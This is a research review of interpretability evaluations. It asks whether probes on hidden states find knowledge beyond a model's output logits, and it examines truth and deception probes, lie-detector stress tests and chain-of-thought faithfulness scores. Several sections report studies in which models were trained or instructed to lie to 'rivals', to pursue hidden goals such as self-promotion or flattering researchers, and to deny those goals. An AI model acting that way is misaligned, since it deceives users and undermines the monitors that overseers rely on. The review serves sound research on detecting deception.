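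*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) instead shows the model all the options and has it choose one. The internal score came from a probe trained to predict the right option. The table compares accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA.

| Model and benchmark | Armstrong: external | Armstrong: internal | Park: external | Park: internal |
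|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 48% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 46% | 59% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 81% | 59% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 80% | 57% | 76% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies did not always use the same number of options, but Qwen's apparent hidden knowledge of science falls from 32 points to zero when the prompt includes the options. Its ordinary answers are then more accurate than the internal score in the first study. Armstrong and colleagues have since retitled their paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

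TruthfulQA is an exception, with a gap of about 20 points even in the second study. Some of that gap may be specific to the dataset. Armstrong and colleagues' internal score improved the TruthfulQA accuracy of three small models by 38 to 45 points when they derived it from TruthfulQA itself, but by only 5 to 13 points when they derived it from ARC-Challenge.

Other studies use only the generated text as the external score. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its text. This comparison cannot show whether the better estimate was already available from the output probabilities.

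Park and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. They train one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose, and find that the two probes use different directions in the hidden state. They then modify the hidden state to make the two predictions agree, which improves accuracy. They did not test how much of the gap could be closed using the output alone, so the result does not show that closing it requires access to hidden states.

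### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this claim using 600 short logical arguments, made by writing out 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model is given the premises and the conclusion and must answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows.

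Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES on all 1,200 trials. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. Villuri and colleagues then looked for the correct verdict at three levels of access, which they call a ladder.

| What the observer reads | AUROC for valid against invalid |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.500 |
| The logit margin, YES minus NO | 0.887 |
| A probe on the hidden state at layer 18 | 0.964 |

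They trained the probe on 29 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 30, so it could not succeed by memorising a structure. The margin can be computed without any training.

The margin accounts for 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing, so comparing only the first and last rows would overstate the model's hidden knowledge. The answer reflects only the margin's sign, which contains no information here because every margin is positive.

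The margins average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, using their standard deviation across trials. Villuri and colleagues call this the threshold offset. It resembles an exam with a pass mark below everyone's score, so all the candidates pass, but ranking them by mark still works well.

### Repairing the answers with one number

If the offset is the problem, subtracting a constant from the margin should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, again rotating which structure was held out. Subtracting about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. This is close to the best any threshold could do if the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, since an AUROC of 0.887 would then allow an accuracy of about 80%.

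The repair does not need labelled examples. Placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%, though this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. The right constant depends on the prompt, so a constant fitted to one wording worked less well on others.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem mainly to have moved the threshold rather than taught the model logic. Accuracy was higher still, at 90.2%, when the model could reason at length, which suggests that reasoning also adds computation.

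The offset also explains much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some such correlation is inevitable because the sign of the margin determines the answer. It is more informative that, within each model, the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, which means that changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the ranking.

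The offset can appear without training that rewards agreeable answers. The version of the 0.6B model without that training already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time.

### What the probe adds to the margin

The probe's advantage over the margin is the part of the gap that the threshold cannot explain. It was much smaller in larger models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
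|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The fall to 0.008 partly reflects a ceiling, because the 8B model's margin leaves room for a gain of only 0.020. The probe closes about two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score at 0.6B and about 40% of it at 8B. It also corrects some of the larger models' mistakes. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time. But it also got some trials wrong that the model got right, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%.

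Even this remaining information may be in the output. The margin is a single number computed from two logits, and Villuri and colleagues did not train a classifier on the other logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues found with images that those other logits can contain information that the "Yes" and "No" logits lack.

It is also unclear how much of the verdict counts as knowledge. A probe on hidden states scored 0.817 when the prompts omitted the premises and 0.962 when they included them, so the wording of a conclusion is often enough to predict whether it is valid. The exception was a set of false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words. On those, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much stronger evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the argument.

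Formatting failures can also lead to overstating hidden knowledge. When the 8B model could write freely, its accuracy was 84.8%, lower than the 4B model's 93.2%, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe with the generated text would have counted those failures as knowledge the model had but did not express.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnostic for cases where a model's answers are no better than chance.

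| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | About as low | Neither |

"Absent" here means that a linear probe finds little more than the margin does. A more flexible probe might still find something.

Villuri and colleagues tested the diagnostic on a second task, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model must answer whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, a result they diagnose as "absent".

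On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task. The margin accounts for less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, so moving the threshold would not recover most of what the probe detects, and this case is closer to concealed than to miscalibrated. In a 1.7B model, the margin reached 0.799 on the maze task, and a new threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. Villuri and colleagues report no probe score for that model, so we don't know whether the gap on the maze task also shrinks with scale.

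One of their results fits none of the three diagnoses. When they asked the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03. The verdict was still in the output, but almost perfectly reversed. Reversing the sign of the margin would correct this, but changing the threshold would not.

The diagnostic also helps in reading other studies. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong result into an earlier step. A probe detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of the listed output measures exceeded 0.70. Those output measures capture general uncertainty about the next words, so the gap need not mean that the models were concealing what they knew. The matching external score would be the yes/no margin when the model is asked whether the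 earlier step is correct. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong.

### When the model writes its own answer

One-word verification has an advantage as a test because the word YES looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A longer answer can contain visible errors. Villuri and colleagues found this when they initially asked models to write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which were correct.

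They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The table gives AUROCs on material the classifiers had not been trained on.

| How answers were labelled | Ten visible features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
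| Language-model judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the two kinds of features added nothing, because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which were visible in the text. For predictions made before the answer, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

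A separate problem was that most of the "correct" labels were wrong. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. A label based on shared keywords depends partly on the answer's length and form, so any measure that reflects length and form can predict the label. Villuri and colleagues therefore warn that such labels can create an apparent internal signal that passes transfer tests.

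*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary question answering. Many studies judge whether an answer is correct by how many words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. On Mistral's answers to real search queries, one detector based on the geometry of hidden states scored 0.925 with such labels, but 0.678 when a language model judged correctness instead. The score for perplexity, an output measure, also fell, from 0.852 to 0.584. Simple statistics of answer length did about as well as more complicated detectors.

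These findings are more relevant to Orgad and colleagues' study than to Gekhman and colleagues'. Orgad and colleagues let models write freely, labelled most of their datasets with automatic rules, and had no baseline built from the answers' visible features. Their result may still be right, because short factual answers are easier to match automatically than logical conclusions, and a wrong city name looks much like a right one. Gekhman and colleagues used a language-model judge and compared short answers to the same question, which leaves fewer visible clues to which one is correct.

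### What remains of the claim about facts

Villuri and colleagues write that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for one-word logical verification in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Short maze paths are a partial exception in their study, which did not test factual recall.

Their main mechanism cannot explain the 40% gap either. K compares candidate answers to the same question and uses no threshold, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. But a bias towards particular answers could lower K. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, perhaps because the name often appears near "B58". An external score could correct for this by subtracting how likely each answer is without the question. Gekhman and colleagues did not include such a correction, so the factual gap might shrink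 under a better external score. The logic experiments do not show that it would.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that models store facts they often fail to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Calderon and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the 40% figure, suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

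A probe of correctness may also measure something other than whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. They found that the hidden states for one class of false answers largely overlap with those for true answers, so standard detectors fail to tell them apart.

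The choice of training examples can add another confound. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a correctness probe to measure retained knowledge and describes the measure as independent of the model's final output. The probe's training set pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, taken from the model's own generations when possible. On questions the model usually gets wrong, a probe could tell the two apart by recognising which answer the model would have given.

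## Truth probes whose labels match the expected answer

When a probe is trained only on truthful answers, the labels for the truth and for the answer the model is expected to give are the same, so "truth probe" and "expected-answer probe" describe it equally well.

Calling the probe a truth probe can mislead someone who uses it to monitor a model that may lie. If the probe tracks the expected answer instead of the truth, it will classify a lie as true.

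### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and designed the ally-and-rival game to separate the two labels. The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message, states the secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

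The model answers with a letter, using a random code that changes on every trial. One prompt might assign L to 0 and K to 1, while another reverses them or uses different letters. Without this code, the model would answer "0" or "1" directly, and a probe could do well on ally trials just by detecting the symbol the model was about to write. The table shows the labels for one pair of trials that differ only in who is asking.

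| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The probes are linear and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Jayabahu trained one set on ally trials only and another on a mix of ally and rival trials, then tested both on new rival trials. The training label was always the true bit.

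### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials, the truth labels match the prescribed-answer labels, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on those trials are the same probe and give identical scores on any new trial.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. Suppose a probe scores two rival trials where the bit is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two where it is 0 at 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs that combine a 1 with a 0, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit is 0.25. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75, because the positive and negative cases swap. The two AUROCs always sum to one on rival trials, since every pair ranked correctly for one label is ranked wrongly for the other, and ties count as half for both.

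An ally-trained probe that scores near zero for truth therefore detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Reversing its ranking would recover the truth on these trials, so the low score does not show that the model has hidden or lost it. Jayabahu cites two earlier studies in which deception probes averaged below chance (0.374 and 0.376), but does not claim that aliasing explains those results.

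### Training on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained some models to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and only instructed others to answer this way. The table gives final-layer AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials.

| Model and method | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
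| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, different settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the ally-trained probe ranks rival trials almost perfectly backwards, but the mixed-trained probe recovers the bit from the same hidden states. The mixed-trained probe was trained to rank both allies and rivals correctly, so it is not just the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The inversion also depends on depth. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe was perfect in earlier layers, then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27.

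The last two models had not learned the game. They gave rivals the same bit every time, which was false about half the time because the true bit was random. The changing letters hid this, because a fixed answer still produces varied letters. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the rate of false answers separately for each value of the bit.

These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The mixed-trained probe had 700 training examples, about twice as many as the ally-trained one, and these included labelled rival trials. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would have no such examples.

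The study also does not establish whether an inverted probe follows the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer. The two are identical when the model plays perfectly, and the evidence from imperfect players is weak and conflicting. In the instructed Gemma model, a score equal to the model's actual answer would have an AUROC of about 0.20 if the truthful answers were spread evenly over both bits. The probe's AUROC was well below that, at 0.015, which suggests that it follows the prescribed answer. But the probes did not invert in the two models that always told rivals the same bit, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, which suggests that probes follow the actual answer.

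### A bit the model has to work out

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe with perfect accuracy might be reading a copy of that input rather than anything the model worked out or believes. In the rewarded Gemma model, a probe could already read the bit perfectly at layer 4.

Jayabahu partly addressed this with prompts that give two quantities and a rule (for example, the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q). In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-trained probe scored at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not reading a copied token. A probe trained on two versions of the puzzle and tested on two others still scored 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers.

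In a repeat of this experiment, the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374. That model played poorly, giving false answers to 54.5% of rivals and correct answers to 73.3% of allies. Three attempts to train a model with rewards on the harder game failed. Reliable deception and a nearly perfect inversion therefore occurred together only when the prompt stated the bit.

The puzzle produced a second case of aliasing. When the rule always tested whether the first quantity was greater, the bit and "the first quantity is large" always had the same label. A probe trained on those prompts was perfect at layer 16, but scored 0.000 there when the rule was reversed.

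### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or training stages often fit a new probe for each one. A difference in scores can then come from the model's hidden states or from the probes. Applying the same frozen probe to every prompt or stage rules out the probes as the cause.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, in a version of the game without the letter code. One served as the reference for the frozen probe. Across the other 14, probes refitted on ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. They disagreed most on one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had been 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation could not have distinguished them.

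Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in probe scores. Two instructions produced false answers to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe can also mislead. Probes trained on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 on the puzzles that required a comparison, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both results shows whether a conclusion depends on whether the probe is frozen or refitted.

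Comparing models that behave differently can also mislead. The ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a rewarded Llama model and at least 0.985 on an instructed one, but the instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals. The gap therefore doesn't show that rewarded deception hides the truth more deeply. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models where both members played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both.

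### Alice and Bob

The ambiguity between truth and expected output was known before this work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it named "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "20 + 13 = 43" true. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models.

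They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They noted that the training labels matched both the correct answer and "what the model will output". On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's answers.

Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Both figures come from the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. The researchers chose this layer using only the training context, so they didn't need labelled lies to choose it.

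Mallen and colleagues also trained probes with correct labels on Bob's own prompts. At the final layer these scored about 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts, so probes could still read the truth where the model answered wrongly. Jayabahu's mixed training closely resembles this test. That later study added the random letter code, models that learned to deceive through reward, and the proof that the two AUROCs sum to one.

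### Truth and likely text

A truth probe can also pick up how likely the text is instead of whether it is true, because true statements are often more likely text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between truth and the log-probability of the text for Llama 2 70B. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and 0.95 for statements that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning. Adding "not" made the correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

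As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. The remedy of mixed training can also be applied to likelihood. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities generalised better than those trained on plain statements alone, mainly because they did better on other negated statements.

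The control shows that these models represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is. However, Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and say that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with each model's yes/no confidence on the same kind of statements, using the half that the model judged most confidently. A logistic probe had a higher AUROC than the model's confidence in all 15 models, and a mean-difference probe did in 11.

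The same problem arises when researchers use truth probes to study belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims the character would have rejected. Role-play lowered truth scores less for the first group than for the second.

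Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement rather than belief. This is plausible here because a claim Darwin would have made is also more likely to appear in text written in Darwin's voice. They defend the probes by citing the generalisation that Marks and Tegmark found, but those tests did not involve characters with different beliefs.

One of their results depends less on the choice of probe. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made a model broadly malicious raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Both figures come from refitted probes, but a frozen probe gave equal or larger increases for the malicious models.

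### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A correctness probe is similarly ambiguous, because a model usually classifies its correct answers as correct and its wrong answers as wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model misclassifies its own answer. In one example, a model answers 197 for 14 × 14 (the correct answer is 196), then assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

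Lu sampled answers to mathematics and film-trivia questions from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question that produced both right and wrong answers, he kept one of each, provided the model judged both with at least 70% confidence. The critical test compares wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. A probe that reads correctness should rank the right answers higher.

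A mean-difference probe trained only on correctness labels in one subject ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in the other subject, in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction. Lu then separated the part of the hidden state associated with endorsement from the part associated with correctness. The endorsement part transferred above chance in every case, while the correctness part scored below chance. Controlling for the answer's probability and length did not remove this difference.

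A probe that works on a new subject may be reading the model's endorsement of an answer rather than the answer's correctness, because endorsement also carries over between subjects. The model will also state its endorsement if asked, and the probe of Kumaran and colleagues closely followed the model's later verdict. Lu's cases are confident disagreements selected for the test, so they do not show how often a correctness probe would be misled in ordinary use.

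### Labels in deception data

Deception probes often learn from pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. The label then records which instruction the model received, but researchers want to know whether it lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree, if each instruction covers half the examples and only the deceptive one calls for a lie:

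agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction].

A Llama model lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the instruction matches whether the model lied in 78.5% of examples. If the model always obeyed, the two labels would match in every example, and no amount of data could show which one the probe tracks. Greater obedience therefore makes the dataset look cleaner but makes it harder to establish what the probe measures.

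Jayabahu also tested whether a probe trained on the instruction could tell which answers were lies when every prompt contained a deceptive instruction. Only two held-out wordings had enough disobedient answers to measure this, and their final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. Another test followed the usual practice of inserting a fixed response. The response made no claim about the bit, so it was not a lie, but the probe still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings.

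von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on datasets that set truth against other labels.

| Competing label | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples and a scoring rule favour false answers, making a false answer more likely |
| The character's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but need not say so |
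| Compliance | The wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, and the right answer breaks it |

Every probe failed at least one test. Many also failed on answers that models gave while playing characters such as flat-earthers, especially when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to predict the label.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. The training data were designed with compliance in mind, so the result on that test is weaker evidence of general robustness than the other two. Their definition of a lie also matters. They count a flat-earther's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even though the user may have requested the role.

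Other researchers treat such answers as honest. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often wrongly flag open sarcasm, characters with limited knowledge, and lines that the model is reciting or translating. The same probe response to a character's false claim could therefore count as correct in one of these studies and as an error in the other.

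### When the transcript cannot supply the label

A harder test uses statements that are lies from one model but honest from another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call these introspective falsehoods, because the label depends on what the model believes. They used a dataset of 163,016 transcripts to train probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, and tested whether the probes generalised to introspective falsehoods.

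In the first test, the researchers found exam questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that sometimes made it switch. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe was close to perfect, but so was the difference between the model's own log-probabilities for the two replies.

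Those results exclude the model's written reasoning. When the researchers included it for other models, every AUROC rose or stayed about the same. But the hint appeared in the reasoning in 98 to 100% of deceptive cases and 60 to 74% of honest ones. Checking whether the hint appears would give an AUROC of roughly 0.62 to 0.70, so part of the improvement may come from text that anyone could read.

The second test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. The probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, while the Qwen models' own yes/no log-probabilities scored 0.70 to 0.96. However, a language-model judge assigned the labels by reading the answers, so the labels can be determined from the text alone. A probe could also raise its score by recognising the topic, because the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model.

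The hidden-goal test comes closest to ensuring that the label can't be inferred from the text. It used eight versions of one model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). After removing the reasoning, the researchers compared false denials of a model's own goal with true denials of other goals. They also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and used its yes/no log-probabilities as a baseline.

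| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Yes/no baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives apparent Anthropic researchers uncritical praise | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
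| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The probes detect lies that cannot be detected from the denial alone, but so do the output logits. Even if every text monitor fails a test, a probe's success on it therefore doesn't show that the probe uses information missing from the output. The two methods may still detect different lies, since their results differ considerably between models.

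The cloud-provider model gives the clearest comparison. It pursues its goal when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer and behaves normally when the user is on the free tier, so the same denial is a lie in the first case and honest in the second. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials and flagged only 2% of the free-tier ones. But even on the free tier, denials of the cloud-provider goal tended to score higher than denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745), so the subject of the question or a trace of the training may raise the score even when the model isn't lying.

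The label also depends on what the model believes, which is hard to verify. *Did you lie?* warns that different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the mathematics model may not believe it has a hidden goal when nothing in the conversation brings the goal up. When they added an example of the model answering a mathematics question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the transcript, so the probe may be detecting a contextual falsehood like those it was trained on.

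## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores that follow accuracy

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. A model might instead settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible argument for it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning.

Researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so they often change its written reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. The resulting faithfulness score is meant to describe the model's internal computation but is based entirely on its outputs, and it may mostly reflect how often the model is right.

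### Removing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. The score is 0 if the answer never changes, and higher if the answer depends on more of the reasoning. The table shows results for a 175-billion-parameter model on five of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

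| Questions | Faithfulness score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The score falls as accuracy rises, and the three other sets roughly fit the same pattern.

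To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They took a high share as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than the largest model, so they concluded that smaller models often reason more faithfully.

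Accuracy limits the values this measure can take. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right without reasoning and 92 right with it. It made 10 errors without reasoning and 8 with it, so it was right both times on at least 82 questions, and those answers must match. A weaker model that gets 40 right without reasoning and 70 right with it must have changed at least 30 answers, so at most 70 can match. The strong model will therefore score as less faithful however it reasons.

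### A replication and a bias towards letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other model families (Llama 2, Pythia DPO and FLAN-T5). They found similar trends in some of them, but the smallest Pythia models scored high because they kept choosing the same letter.

The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same letter with and without reasoning on 99.8% of ARC-Challenge questions, although its accuracy was no better than guessing. When the researchers put the options in a different order for each condition, it chose the same option only 23% of the time. The model scored 100% on TruthfulQA because the correct option there was always A. Shuffling the options reduced its score to 26%.

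To correct for this bias, Bentham and colleagues divided the same-answer rate by how often a model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after they shuffle the options. After this correction, more accurate models appeared less faithful, and the R² between unfaithfulness and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.740, a correlation of about 0.86.

The correction itself creates some of this correlation. A model that always answers A has a same-answer rate of 1 and a same-letter rate of 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that guesses at random among four options also scores 1, because both rates are 0.25. A perfect model has a same-answer rate of 1, but its same-letter rate is only about 0.25 because the correct letter stays the same after about a quarter of shuffles, so its corrected score is about 4.

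The division is only part of the explanation, however. Counting matching answers with and without reasoning, with the options in a different order each time, gave an even higher R² of 0.862. Even the raw rates follow accuracy closely in capable models. On ARC-Easy, the three Llama 2 models gave matching answers 76%, 83% and 92% of the time, and their accuracies with reasoning were 73%, 83% and 92%.

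Some of the paper's other data look wrong. On ARC-Easy, for example, it lists identical results for FLAN-T5 models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters. A few errors like this could change the R² somewhat but are unlikely to have produced such a strong correlation.

### What the correlation can show

A valid faithfulness score could also correlate with accuracy. Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to rely less on their reasoning, since a model that can already answer a question confidently needs it less. If they are right, strong models' reasoning on easy questions is post hoc, and a valid score should detect this.

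*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical questions, where a faithfulness score rose with difficulty in all six models tested (rank correlation 0.41). But the study defined difficulty by how often models answered correctly, so we can't tell from its result whether the score depends on difficulty itself or on accuracy. The hardest group also had only 23 questions.

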